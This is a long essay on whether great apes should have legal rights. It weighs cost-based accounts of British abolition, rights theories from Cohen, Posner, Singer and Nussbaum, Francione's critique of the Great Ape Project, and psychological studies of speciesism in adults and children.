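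Lester concludes that Kaufmann and Pape were really describing a humanitarianism of self-interest. That fits many of the politicians, but not the voters they were courting, who paid higher taxes and more for sugar. Marginal Revolution reports a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology best explained parliamentary support for the patrols. The 1850 vote on abandoning the patrols is harder to interpret because some members may have been voting to save the government. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained at the time that Lord John Russell, the prime minister, had turned it into a vote of confidence.

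Britain did once put cheaper sugar ahead of its opposition to slavery. In 1846, after popular pressure to lower the price, Parliament began to equalise the duties on slave-grown and free-grown sugar. Production boomed in Brazil and Cuba, and by the end of the decade traders were shipping more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa.

Even if the true cost was half Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, Britain's record refutes the claim that cost decides everything. The emancipation of 1833 also counts against the claim that expensive causes get only sympathy, since it gave people a binding right to freedom. The claim that cost sets the timing fits the record fairly well. Wars, prices and elections affected when Britain acted and how hard it tried, but they do not explain why it wanted to end the trade.

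### Why apes may be a harder case

Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists the resistance of enslaved people alongside moral principle and economic convenience as explanations for British abolitionism. Enslaved people rebelled in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831. Gelien Matthews, another of the historians in Walvin and Radburn's discussion, describes how abolitionists used these revolts to warn Parliament that only justice could keep the colonies secure. Keeping slavery was becoming more dangerous, so abolition looked like a smaller sacrifice. Captive apes sometimes attack people, but they cannot pose this kind of threat to a government.

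Enslaved people could also speak for themselves. British abolitionists arranged speaking tours and paid for books in which freed Africans answered the claim that they were incapable of reason. Apes depend on primatologists to describe their abilities and on lawyers to say what they want.

Revolts do less to explain why Britain pursued foreign slave ships, since captives bound for Cuba or Brazil posed no danger to it. Kaufmann and Pape find that Britain gained no noticeable wealth or power from helping them. Nicholas Radburn disagrees, arguing that the campaign gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and later to colonise Africa. If Kaufmann and Pape are right, this campaign is the part of abolition most like helping apes. This part cost only 0.05% of national income, though it also led to deaths and diplomatic trouble.

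Kaufmann and Pape doubt that many people will make large sacrifices just to help foreigners, and suspect that moral campaigns that require them succeed mainly as part of an effort to reform society at home. Ape campaigners have no bloc of voters who believe that their own salvation depends on the outcome.

### What the cost view predicts for apes

If what the powerful stand to lose matters as much as the sceptics think, bans on ape experiments would come first in countries whose laboratories use few apes or none. Countries that use many would follow only after researchers had found substitutes. Parliaments would be willing to pass resolutions but slow to enforce them, as happened in Spain after 2008. People would be least willing to protect apes when doing so meant giving up land or income, which for wild apes usually means leaving forest uncleared. On Buchanan and Powell's account, richer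 and safer countries would also act before others, and a war or an epidemic could reverse what campaigners had won.

The three versions differ on what campaigners contribute. If protection depends only on how much the powerful would lose, countries with equally little to lose should act alike whether or not anybody campaigns. If the potential loss affects only the timing, protection should follow campaigning, but only once that loss has shrunk. If it determines only whether concern becomes binding rights, sympathy should be common everywhere, but courts should grant rights only where the ruling moves a single animal and harms no industry.

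The American lawsuits are a problem for all three. Sending seven chimpanzees from a roadside zoo to a sanctuary would cost the public very little, and the Michigan courts still refused. A defender of the cost view can reply that judges were worried about the precedent and the claims that might follow for other animals, and that may be true. But the view becomes untestable if its defenders infer a hidden cost from every refusal and a hidden saving from every success. Testing it requires estimating the cost in money, land or lost research before the outcome is known.

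Kaufmann and Pape's definition of costly moral action offers a fair test of this view. The people who act must justify the policy on moral grounds and end up materially worse off. Most of them should know that it has a cost, and its supporters should bear part of that cost. For apes, a government might close a productive research programme before any substitute existed, or preserve forest that would make valuable farmland for the apes' sake. Any income from tourists or foreign donors would have to be subtracted from the cost. One clear case would refute the claim that cost decides everything. Several cases, lasting for decades in different countries, would greatly weaken the other versions of the view.

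## The view that rights belong to humans

Singer and the sceptics disagree about what moves the powerful, but both think a refusal of rights needs explaining. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments, thought it didn't, because animals cannot have rights. On his view, a court that turns a chimpanzee away is right to do so. People have defended this conclusion with several independent arguments.

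### Rights and duties

American judges take their version from Blackstone. He wrote that everyone who enters society "gives up a part of his natural liberty" and agrees to obey its laws in return for the advantages of living with others. Ackerman reasoned that chimpanzees cannot make this exchange, so they do not belong to the political community that habeas corpus serves. He added that the writ began as the king's right to know why anyone was holding one of his subjects. A New York appeals court had used this argument about duties against Tommy in 2014. Pospis Law's *Court Explains Why Chimpanzees Aren’t “Persons”* reproduces the passage in which the judges said that the law had always defined personhood by both rights and duties, and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties.

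Cohen (1986), in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, reached the same conclusion without appealing to a contract. He defined a right as a claim that one party may make against another, and argued that such claims make sense only among beings who can make and answer them. In his view, a rights holder must grasp rules that bind everyone, including itself, and must be able to notice when what it wants conflicts with what is just. He thought no animal could do this, and that animals cannot commit crimes for the same reason. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a baby zebra has a right not to be eaten by a lion.

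Cohen's examples were mostly dogs, rats, wolves and monkeys. Chimpanzees are a harder case because they share food, tend injured companions and warn each other of danger, and some of their supporters describe these acts as duties. Cohen would have answered that helping a companion is different from judging that a general rule requires it. Campaigners do not need to refute this argument, and some of them accept it.

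Comstock, Singer and Lerner (2026), in *Motion for Leave to File Late Amicus Brief*, told the Michigan Supreme Court that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, but Ackerman had the social contract backwards. The philosophers John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that people have natural rights before any government exists, and that governments exist to protect those rights. Nobody can give up a right they do not already have. Liebman, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, a submission by 23 law professors, applied this reasoning to apes, arguing that a chimpanzee that has made no bargain has given up none of its natural liberty and so must still have all of it.

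That follows only if the chimpanzee already had natural liberty, and the classical writers did not think so. Locke, in the pages Comstock and his co-authors cite, assumed that lower creatures exist for human use. Blackstone called natural liberty a gift from God to man, who alone received free will. A defender of Ackerman's ruling could therefore drop the contract argument and say that rights exist before any contract but belong only to beings with free will, which is close to Cohen's position. The historical reply shows that the judge chose a poor theory to support the ruling, but it does not show that apes have any rights.

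The objection about infants, which Welch raised in her Michigan dissent, is stronger, because babies cannot bear duties either and so would have no rights. Hobbes accepted this consequence and wrote that "over natural fools, children, or madmen there is no law", but no modern court would. Comstock and colleagues add the case of adults who can bear duties and break them. If rights were society's side of a bargain, murderers would lose all their rights by breaking it, yet the American Constitution protects them from cruel and unusual punishment.

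Later philosophers repaired the theory by making the contract hypothetical. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Anyone who might turn out to be severely disabled would want disabled people protected. Comstock and his co-authors adopt an extension of this argument from the philosopher Mark Rowlands. People don't choose their species any more than they choose a disability, so those behind the veil should also allow for turning out to be chimpanzees. But whoever sets up the thought experiment decides what its participants might turn out to be, and someone who doubts that people owe apes justice will leave out chimpanzees.

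Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues in a passage quoted by Liebman and colleagues that contract theorists confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Ordinary contract law separates the two. A Michigan statute, for example, lets an outsider enforce a promise that two other people made for the outsider's benefit, but the outsider has that right only because the two parties meant to confer it. The comparison therefore fits a legislature granting apes rights better than a judge finding that apes already had them.

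Comstock, Singer and Lerner prefer to start from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that rights exist to protect important interests. Mill thought the reasons for protecting children by law applied "not less strongly" to animals. His account explains why a child's duties grow with age while basic protections stay the same, and why criminals keep some rights. It fits existing law better than the duties test does. However, Mill grounded rights in general utility, so any harm that a right for apes caused humans would count against that right. Comstock, Singer and Lerner address this in one sentence of the brief, where they say they know of no compelling evidence of unavoidable social costs.

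### Membership of a kind

Cohen had anticipated the objection about infants and disabled people. He wrote that the capacity for moral judgement should not be tested in humans one at a time, because "the issue is one of kind". In his view, someone with severe brain damage still belongs to a kind of being that makes moral choices and can refuse to take part in an experiment, and "what humans retain when disabled, animals have never had." Richard Cupp, an American law professor and a leading critic of animal personhood, similarly ties the rights of infants to their place in the human community. The New York judges of 2014 made a similar point in a footnote, saying that humans can bear legal responsibility "collectively", even if some individuals cannot.

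Comstock and his co-authors reply that although Americans collectively elect a president, it does not follow that American children may vote. Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, objects that on Cohen's principle a student could fail every assignment and still pass the course because the other students were passing.

Defenders can answer that grades are meant to sort individuals and basic rights are not. This is reasonable, because a state that examined people's minds before protecting them would be frightening, and a rule that covers every human makes the examination unnecessary. This supports including all humans, but it gives no reason to exclude anyone else. A law could protect every human without a test and also protect chimpanzees.

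So Cohen needs the kind to matter in itself. The philosopher Jeff McMahan tested this idea with an imaginary "Superchimp", a chimpanzee that has acquired all the abilities of a normal human. If rights depended only on what is typical of a species, Superchimp would have none. One can avoid that result by saying that rights come either from an individual's own abilities or from those typical of its kind. Comstock and his co-authors object that this gives disabled people their rights for a different reason from everyone else, which violates equality. This objection seems weak, since people can hold equal rights on different grounds, as citizens by birth and by naturalisation do. A better objection is that nobody has explained why the abilities of other members of one's species should matter.

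Perhaps the most promising explanation is that a human who can never reason has suffered a misfortune, while a chimpanzee that cannot reason morally has lost nothing. That may well justify giving the human special help. It has less bearing on whether someone may cage the chimpanzee, because how much a cage harms an animal depends on that animal.

Singer compares preference for one's own species to racism, a comparison Cohen called "atrocious". Cohen argued that races do not differ in any way that matters morally, whereas humans and rats differ enormously, and that anyone who ignores this will misjudge what they owe to each. "I am a speciesist," he wrote. He was right that the comparison proves nothing until someone shows that species is as morally irrelevant as race. But his case would have looked harder if he had contrasted humans with chimpanzees instead of rats.

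### Posner's appeal to intuition

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, thought the preference for humans needed no reason. He and Singer argued about it in five days of letters in the online magazine Slate, reprinted as *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner* (2001). Posner began with the fact that people, like other animals, prefer their own kind. In his example, a dog is about to bite an infant, and the only way to stop it is to cause the dog more pain than the bite would cause the child. If equal pains matter equally, we should let the dog bite. Posner thought any normal person would find that monstrous, and that if philosophy disagreed, "it is philosophy that will have to go".

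Singer answered that such reactions probably come from our evolutionary history, which explains but does not justify them, and that people once felt just as sure about race and homosexuality. Posner replied that those older intuitions rested on factual mistakes, which evidence could correct. A person who puts the infant first need not be wrong about any fact.

In his second letter, Posner also wrote that ethical argument "is and should be powerless" against firm moral instincts. Yet he said in the same letter that he was not claiming the preference for humans was justified, only that philosophy could not change it, and wrote, "If we were cats we would put cats first." Singer asked what "should be" meant, and argued that if Posner had reasons for saying it, he was engaging in ethical argument himself.

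Posner conceded a lot when he made his remark about cats, because he claimed only that the preference is stubborn. Anyone who says that courts are right to refuse apes personhood needs it to be justified. But Singer's starting point may be no firmer. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom BioEdge quotes, thinks it would be hard to find anything except intuition to support drawing the line at sentience.

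The two men also disagreed about what changes people's minds. Posner credited new facts, material change, personal example and appeals to emotion, and pointed out that years of argument had not ended American slavery without a war. Singer cited readers who told him that *Animal Liberation* had changed their lives, including the owner of a leather shop. Neither had strong evidence. The book's photographs may have moved readers more than its reasoning did, as Posner suggested, but Parliament's vote to free Britain's slaves in 1833 fits his account badly. He expected people to do more for animals as they learned more about animal suffering and found cheap ways to reduce it, which is close to what the cost view predicts.

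### Fears about where a right would lead

Some opponents would refuse apes personhood even if the theory behind it were sound. Campaigners often point out that a chimpanzee can do things that some humans with full legal rights cannot. Cupp fears that if judges accept intelligence as a route to personhood, they and the public will slowly get used to judging humans by intelligence too, and protection for people with severe cognitive disabilities will erode. He does not accuse campaigners of wanting this. A letter writer in The Nation quoted a similar worry from the anthropologist Jonathan Marks, who asked whether people who lose the ability to reason and communicate would forfeit their rights.

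Posner pressed Singer on the same point. He said that Singer's principles would rank a chimpanzee's life above that of a human with a profound mental disability, and that if a human life were worth a hundred times as much as a chimpanzee's, they would require killing one person to save 101 chimpanzees. Singer denied that anyone could add up mental abilities in that way. He said that people who are still well care about how others will treat them if they develop dementia, and that we should follow any wishes they have expressed. Posner replied that a doctor who killed a patient with dementia would be guilty of murder even if the patient had signed a contract asking for it, so the law must be protecting something besides the patient's wishes.

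That is a good point against Singer's account of killing, but ape campaigners do not need that account. Wise never made autonomy a requirement for liberty, so no human would lose anything under his test. Cupp, though, fears gradual drift. Logic cannot rule that out, because it is a prediction about how judges and voters will behave over decades. The studies that link ranking humans far above animals with racial prejudice are weak evidence against it.

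The second fear is that the expansion would never end. Ackerman said that an exception for intelligent animals has "no natural stopping point", and quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. The legal scholar Richard Epstein has long objected that any trait used to justify rights for chimpanzees will also be found in animals that people depend on for food and medicine. Posner foresaw "bizarre vistas of social engineering", such as a government forcing vegetarianism on the 49% of its citizens who want to eat meat. Cohen was most concerned about medicine, and wrote that every new drug must first be tried on some living being, which will be a human if it is not an animal. The Great Ape Project did intend apes to be only a first step.

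Nussbaum (2026), in *Amicus Curiae Brief on Behalf of Professor Martha Nussbaum*, offers judges a way to limit any rights they grant. Her "capabilities approach", which grew out of work with the economist Amartya Sen, starts from what people are actually able to do and be. For humans she lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and affiliation with others, and she calls a society unjust if it fails to guarantee everyone a minimum level of them. For other animals, the list depends on how the species lives when it is thriving, such as how far its members travel, what groups they form and which objects they use. Wild chimpanzees live in communities of 20 to 200, climb trees and make tools. Nussbaum writes that a court could protect a chimpanzee's climbing and toolmaking without extending the same protection to chickens.

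A judge could use Nussbaum's capabilities theory to decide which rights a chimpanzee should have, but it is less help in deciding which animals should have rights. Nussbaum believes that every sentient creature is entitled to flourish in its own way, and chickens have capabilities of their own. Her theory therefore supports rights for chickens too, though different ones from a chimpanzee's, so it would not reassure people who fear that animal rights would harm the egg industry.

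There are better answers to the fear that extending rights has no stopping point. The law draws plenty of lines where nature has none, such as the voting age, and common-law judges decide one case at a time. More importantly, the lack of a stopping point is a defect only if going further would be wrong. If people do owe something to chickens, a principle is not faulty because it covers them. The objection still has force on the question of who should decide. A judge who frees seven chimpanzees cannot weigh the effects on farming and medicine as a legislature can. Even Welch, who wanted to hear the case, noted that Michigan's legislature could change the state's animal welfare laws.

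### Protection without personhood

None of these arguments permits cruelty. Cohen insisted that people have obligations to animals even though animals have no rights. He wrote that he owed his dog exercise and veterinary care, although the dog had no right to them, much as he might owe his son college tuition without his son having a right to it. In 2014 the New York judges said that refusing rights to animals did not leave them "defenseless", and pointed to the state's law against torturing or unjustifiably killing them. Posner agreed that people should bear some costs to reduce the suffering of animals on farms and in laboratories.

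On this view, a country that bans painful experiments on apes and punishes neglect has given apes what people owe them, even if it declines to call them persons. But those who reserve rights for humans disagree about how much protection people owe animals. Cohen wanted researchers to use alternatives wherever these gave the same result, yet he also wanted more animal experiments overall, to spare human volunteers. Posner liked the idea of kinder farming if the cost was trivial, but would have left the choice to consumers. Singer replied that the same reasoning would undo laws against child labour.

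Liebman and his co-authors argue that protection of this sort already amounts to a right. Early American cruelty laws mainly guarded the owner's property or public morals. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many states changed these laws so that people could be guilty of cruelty to their own animals. The law professors infer that the statutes now protect animals for their own sake, and that whoever has a legal right is a legal person. They quote a federal appeals court's 2004 statement that animals "have many legal rights". But that case was brought in the name of whales and dolphins, and the court held that the animals could not sue under the statutes that protect them. Such protection still depends on officials to enforce it, whether or not we call it a right.

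Nussbaum uses the Michigan zoo to show how much depends on those officials. A chimpanzee there named Louie spent his first years on a leash as a prop for visitors' photographs. Someone complained in June 2016 to the federal agriculture department, which appears to have done nothing until January 2018. The inspector then found Louie, aged eight, living alone, as he had for at least three years, and judged the zoo's plan to expand its housing "reasonable". Nussbaum's brief is inconsistent about whether keeping Louie alone was lawful. She suggests in the main text that it was, but says in a footnote that it directly violated federal regulations. Either the rules were too weak for an animal that needs company, or nobody enforced them. Cohen could still say that the remedy is better rules and better inspectors, which don't require Louie to be a person.

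### Judging the record by what people owe apes

If a country ended experiments on apes but its courts refused to free any, Singer would call this unfinished progress. Someone who agrees with Cohen would say that a dominant species had recognised its obligations and rightly gone no further. They would agree on the facts, so court refusals show a moral failing by dominant agents only if people owe apes the rights that the courts refused.

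Both sides can judge other parts of the record without settling that dispute. Cohen and Posner condemn needless suffering as firmly as Singer does, so both sides would consider unenforced cruelty laws a failure. Both could also credit a government that made real sacrifices to spare apes pain, whether or not it called them persons.

A theory that suits the people who hold it also warrants caution. Humans wrote the duties test, and most adult humans pass it without giving anything up. This doesn't make the test wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether those who use it also accept the obligations that come with it. For example, anyone who thinks people owe Louie only the protection of welfare law should be willing to pay for inspectors who arrive in less than nineteen months.

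## The view that apes are favoured for resembling humans

Gary Francione, an American law professor, contributed an essay to *The Great Ape Project* in 1993 and signed its declaration. He later regretted taking part. He objected that the campaign sought rights on the wrong grounds by stressing how much apes' minds resemble human ones. He did not think it asked for too much, since he wants people to stop using animals altogether.

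If he is right, even complete success for the ape campaigns would say little about how dominant agents treat weaker beings unlike themselves.

### Francione's objection

Francione set out his case in 2006 in *The Great Ape Project: Not so Great*, published on his website, The Abolitionist Approach. He was responding to a fundraising letter in which an anti-vivisection society said that chimpanzees share 96% of our genes, live in families, and have personalities and needs "just like you and me". Francione agreed that nobody should experiment on chimpanzees, but he thought the reason was that they are sentient. He considered sentience sufficient for personhood, and noted that the mice and rats in the same laboratories are sentient too.

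He objected that such appeals imply that only humanlike animals have rich lives. He wrote that rats too have emotions and social ties, and that a plastic cage the size of a shoebox frustrates them. He also objected to treating humanlike reasoning as morally valuable in itself. He saw no reason why it should count for more than the ability to fly, which neither humans nor other apes have, and argued that people rank reasoning first because they are good at it. He compared the campaign to a human rights movement that sought rights for the cleverest people first and hoped to extend them to everyone else later.

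The example of flight shows that abilities matter more than Francione allows. A cage harms a bird partly because the bird can fly, even if sentience is enough to make the harm matter morally.

Francione also predicted that the strategy would fail. In The Abolitionist Approach's *Only Sentience Matters* (2012), he called it a game that animals can never win, because people have long known how similar apes are to humans and have gone on exploiting them. *Inhuman animals* (Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan, 2023) reviews research showing similar evasion with farm animals, in which people are motivated to play down the animals' minds and so feel less concern for them. But "never" is too strong, since the Home Secretary cited great apes' "cognitive and behavioural characteristics" when Britain announced in 1997 that it would license no more experiments on them.

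Some of the Great Ape Project's own supporters were also uneasy about favouring apes for their resemblance to humans. In *Aping Persons* (1993), a chapter of the original book, the philosopher Steve Sapontzis wrote that the focus on apes rested on "a kind of intellectual bias". But he thought campaigners could use people's preference for humanlike animals without giving up their wider aims.

### Beings instead of persons

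Maneesha Deckha, a Canadian law professor, thinks the idea of a person is part of the problem. Angela Fernandez, a scholar at the University of Toronto, summarises the argument in her review of Deckha's book *Animals as Legal Beings* (2021). The law long reserved full personhood for white, able-bodied men of property, and personhood has not worked well for more vulnerable humans. A chimpanzee that gains personhood by proving itself "human-enough" is accepted on human terms, and its nonhuman traits still look like shortcomings. The animals that remain excluded seem even more like things. Deckha expects most animals to be in this group, including farm animals and the fish that trawlers catch.

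Turnbull (2021), another reviewer, describes Deckha's proposal as a way around the law's "binary outlook" of property or persons. Deckha would create a third legal status, "beingness", based on having a body, depending on relationships and being vulnerable to harm, rather than on the independence and rationality of the traditional legal person. Chickens fit that description as well as chimpanzees do, so no species would have to demonstrate intelligence to qualify.

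Fernandez replies that a new legal term may change very little. In 2015 Quebec amended its civil code to say that animals "are not things" but sentient beings with biological needs. But it put the provision in the part of the code on property and stated that property law still applied to animals. Austria, Germany and Switzerland have similar provisions. Deckha recognises this danger and wants beingness to replace ownership.

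It is harder to say whether Deckha's beings would have rights. If they would, they would already be legal persons in the same thin sense as a company, and if not, beingness looks like a second-best status. Fernandez would keep personhood and recognise a special nonhuman form of it. She points out that rivers, lakes and forests have become legal persons in several countries, so the law does not always require a resemblance to humans. However, a river feels nothing, so making it a legal person doesn't show that anyone has considered its welfare.

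Fernandez also suggests why judges keep refusing to recognise apes as persons. Lawyers ask them to treat an ape as a person in the thin sense, but then present evidence of how human it is, and judges worry that agreeing would mean calling it a person in the fuller, human sense. If she is right, stressing similarity may hurt apes as well as other animals, but her explanation is a guess about judges' thinking.

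### The defence that apes are only the first breach

Cavalieri, in *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, answers Francione by arguing that social reforms often come in stages. In special education, for example, schools first admitted children with mild mental disabilities, and it began to seem obvious only afterwards that profoundly disabled children should have a place too. She thinks apes are a good place to begin because the case for them is hard to resist, and she quotes Francione's own 1993 essay, in which he wrote that apes are so similar to humans that excluding them would be "completely irrational".

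Cavalieri adds that the campaign borrowed its test of mental ability from its opponents. The argument from species overlap shows that they apply the test inconsistently, but it does not endorse the test. Sztybel (2012) defends the project in *Addendum to earlier post regarding* Francione's criticisms by quoting its declaration, which presents the request for apes as part of a broader challenge to the moral importance of species.

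Some opponents fear that including apes would lead to including other animals, which is what Cavalieri hopes for. The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote in 1996 that once apes had equal status on such grounds, there would be "no way to keep out cockroaches".

Whether personhood for apes leads to rights for other animals depends on the reason people accept for granting it. A judge who frees a chimpanzee because it is self-aware helps other self-aware animals, but also gives later judges a reason to turn away a hen. A ruling based on suffering would help the hen too. Francione accepts that campaigners might start with apes, provided they say plainly that sentience is the reason. So he and Cavalieri disagree less about whether to start with apes than about what reason to give. Her approach is more likely to persuade people who already value intelligence, but it may leave them still judging animals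 by intelligence.

### Has the breach widened?

The Nonhuman Rights Project has also sued on behalf of elephants, which are only distantly related to humans, but it chose them by the same test of autonomy it had used for apes. Thomas White, a philosopher who argues that dolphins are persons, complained in 1998 that the Great Ape Project made it harder to recognise animals with very different evolutionary histories. Cavalieri replies that her project opened the way for his campaign. Canada has since banned keeping whales and dolphins in captivity, but people admire these animals, as they do elephants, for their intelligence.

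Nussbaum told the Michigan Supreme Court about several rulings in favour of animals other than apes. In 2000 the High Court of Kerala, in India, held that circus animals are "beings entitled to dignified existence". In 2020 the Islamabad High Court ordered a zoo to release an elephant to a sanctuary and called him a subject of legal rights. Ecuador's Constitutional Court later ruled that individual wild animals have legal rights.

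Of the three rulings, only Islamabad's looks much like a legal gain for apes spreading to other animals. The Kerala judgment came fourteen years before an Argentine court called an orangutan a non-human person, so no court victory for an ape can have prompted it. Ecuador's judges based their ruling, the broadest of the three, on a constitutional provision on the rights of nature, and it did not depend on showing that any animal thinks like a human.

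Laboratories in countries that had stopped experimenting on apes continued to experiment on monkeys. More than thirty years after the Great Ape Project began, rats and chickens have gained little from it, which fits Francione's forecast better than Cavalieri's. But people also use far more chickens and rats than elephants or dolphins, so those who think protection depends on how much people would have to give up would have expected the same result.

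### Comparing animals with humans

Francione also feared that comparing apes with humans would strengthen the belief that humans come first. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) ran three small studies of such comparisons. They suspected that likening animals to humans affects people differently from likening humans to animals. A successful Australian advertisement had likened humans to animals while encouraging people to eat more red meat. It showed the actor Sam Neill dancing with an orangutan and presented the taste for red meat as an instinct.

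In the first study, 36 Australian students spent ten minutes writing about how humans and animals are similar. About half wrote that animals are like humans, and the rest wrote that humans are like animals. All of them then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to care about. Students who had likened animals to humans marked 20.4 on average, against 14.1 for the others. This is a gap of 0.94 standard deviations (*d* = 0.94), and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. But the students chose which comparison to make, so those who already cared about animals may have been more likely to liken them to humans.

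The second study gave 51 students one of two editorials. Those who read that animals are like humans marked 15.0 animals on average, against 10.1 for those who read that humans are like animals (*d* = 0.71). This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers left out two students from the second group who had each marked more than 23 animals, which widened the gap. The editorials also differed in content. One described animals as making choices and understanding cause and effect, while the other focused on human instincts such as hunger and lust.

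The third study fixed the problem with the editorials and added a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 109 Canadian students to write about what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers. The first group marked 14.6 animals on average, the second 10.7 and the control group 10.9. The first group also scored lower on a measure of prejudice against animals, with effect sizes of 0.86 against the second group and 0.74 against the control group. It expressed more concern for human minorities than the second group did, but not significantly more than the control group did.

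These results count against Francione's fear. Likening animals to humans increased concern for animals in general, including farm animals. It seems to have done so partly by making people think about animals' capacity for sensation, while intelligence mattered less. In the first two studies, students who likened animals to humans rated a cow or sheep as more capable of feelings such as pain and fear, but not as significantly more capable of thinking and planning. However, a campaign that compares only apes with humans might work differently, and ticking animals on a list straight after writing an essay requires no sacrifice.

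### Where animals rank

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) developed a scale on which people sort 30 beings and things into four zones of moral concern. The innermost zone, worth three points per item, is for those whose welfare they feel personally obliged to protect. The outermost, worth zero, is for those they think deserve no moral concern. Totals can therefore range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 American adults averaged 44.2, and their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.3.

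Family and friends ranked highest, followed by every other human group except villains. "High-sentience animals", the category that includes apes, came next, above villains and everything else that was not human. The averages are for whole categories, so they do not show whether people care more about apes than about other animals they consider highly sentient. Neither resemblance to humans nor the ability to feel easily explains why the environment ranked above low-sentience animals.

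A 2019 study by Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre gives more direct evidence that resemblance matters. It found that people feel less empathy and compassion for animals more distantly related to humans, according to *Children prioritize humans over animals* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021). But closely related animals also usually look more like us and behave in more familiar ways, so this finding alone can't show which of these matters. Francione's criticism depends both on why people put humans above animals and on why they prefer some animals to others. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) notes that psychologists have mostly studied the first question.

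### Species or mental ability

If people valued humans mainly for their minds, an ape with an equally capable mind should matter as much as a human. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested this in *Humans first* (2022), a set of six studies with 2,217 participants. In one study, 250 American adults imagined a human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease and enough medicine for only one of them. The researchers told them that the two could suffer equally, and that some humans and chimpanzees in the scenario had the same mental abilities. The humans all had cognitive impairments. The researchers excluded anyone who still rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of equally able humans.

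Another 253 adults considered less realistic cases, in which science had raised some chimpanzees to human intelligence or beyond.

| Who had the greater mental ability | Would save the human | No preference | Would save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realistic abilities** | | | |
| The human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Neither, both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Neither, both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
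| The chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| **Including enhanced abilities** | | | |
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In the enhanced cases, people on average favoured the human, with an effect size of 1.64 when the human was more able, 1.07 when the two were equal and 0.42 when the chimpanzee was more able. Ability made a substantial difference, but more people chose the human than the chimpanzee even when the chimpanzee was more able. Caviola, Everett and Faber had already found in *The moral standing of animals* (2019) that people value some species less even after allowing for what they believe about each animal's intelligence and sentience.

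This is a problem for campaigners who expect to persuade people mainly with evidence about apes' minds, because most participants put the human first even after accepting that the minds were equal. However, preferring to rescue a human doesn't imply that caging apes is acceptable. Someone who would give the last dose to a human could still think the chimpanzee should go to a sanctuary, just as parents who would save their own child first don't think other children may be locked up.

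Participants were also more likely to say they would save the more able individual when choosing between two chimpanzees (48.0%) than between two humans (32.4%). Cavalieri objects to this double standard, in which people rank animals by mental level but do not rank humans that way.

Cohen's idea that status comes from what is typical of one's kind does not explain the preference either. Caviola and his co-authors invented extraterrestrial species, some of which were typically as intelligent as humans, and most participants still favoured humans. Many also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, much as Posner said cats would. Others treated humans as more valuable regardless of which species was choosing.

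Surveys suggest that support for apes may be tied to support for other animals. The Speciesism Scale, a six-item questionnaire that measures bias in favour of humans, includes a statement that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life. *Speciesism in AI* (2025), a study of language models, quotes this statement next to an item saying that humans may use animals however they want. Designers of such scales generally keep questions whose answers tend to go together, so people who favour rights for chimpanzees probably object more than others to how people use animals. Caviola and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on the scale were more likely to save a human over a chimpanzee.

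### How children choose

The preference for humans seems to grow stronger with age. Wilks and her co-authors asked 622 people, in two studies, whether to save humans or various numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over as many as 100 animals. Children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. The children valued pigs less than dogs, but most would save ten pigs over one human.

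Children may have cared less about either intelligence or species. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told participants a story in which magic snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them could feel pain equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said they could not decide. The researchers scored a choice for the person as −1, for the monkey as +1 and indecision as 0.

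When the person and the monkey were equally clever, 64 American adults averaged −0.62 and 58 American children averaged −0.14, an effect size of 0.74 for the difference between the age groups. In Spain, 91 adults averaged −0.60 and 94 children averaged −0.18, an effect size of 0.55. When both the person and the monkey were less clever, the effect sizes were 0.84 in the United States and 0.43 in Spain. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards the monkey and adults leaned slightly towards the person.

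The children put less weight on species itself than the adults did. Evidence on whether they also cared less about intelligence was mixed. American children showed a weaker preference for cleverer individuals than American adults did, but Spanish children were much like Spanish adults when choosing between two individuals. The age difference was not significant in every comparison, and it disappeared in the Spanish study when one boat held one person and the other held five monkeys. Caviola and his co-authors also cite a 2025 Polish study in which children favoured humans over monkeys less than adults did.

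These studies are evidence against Posner's view that the preference for humans is a fixed instinct. They do not prove that upbringing creates the preference, because some natural tendencies develop late and all the samples came from Western countries. Still, as children grow up, they learn what people use animals for. The Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?* describes a study in which children aged 6 to 11 chose the order in which to save 19 animals, including a human. The results suggested that children may be less inclined than adults to value animals for what they offer people.

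### Whether more reasoning brings wider concern

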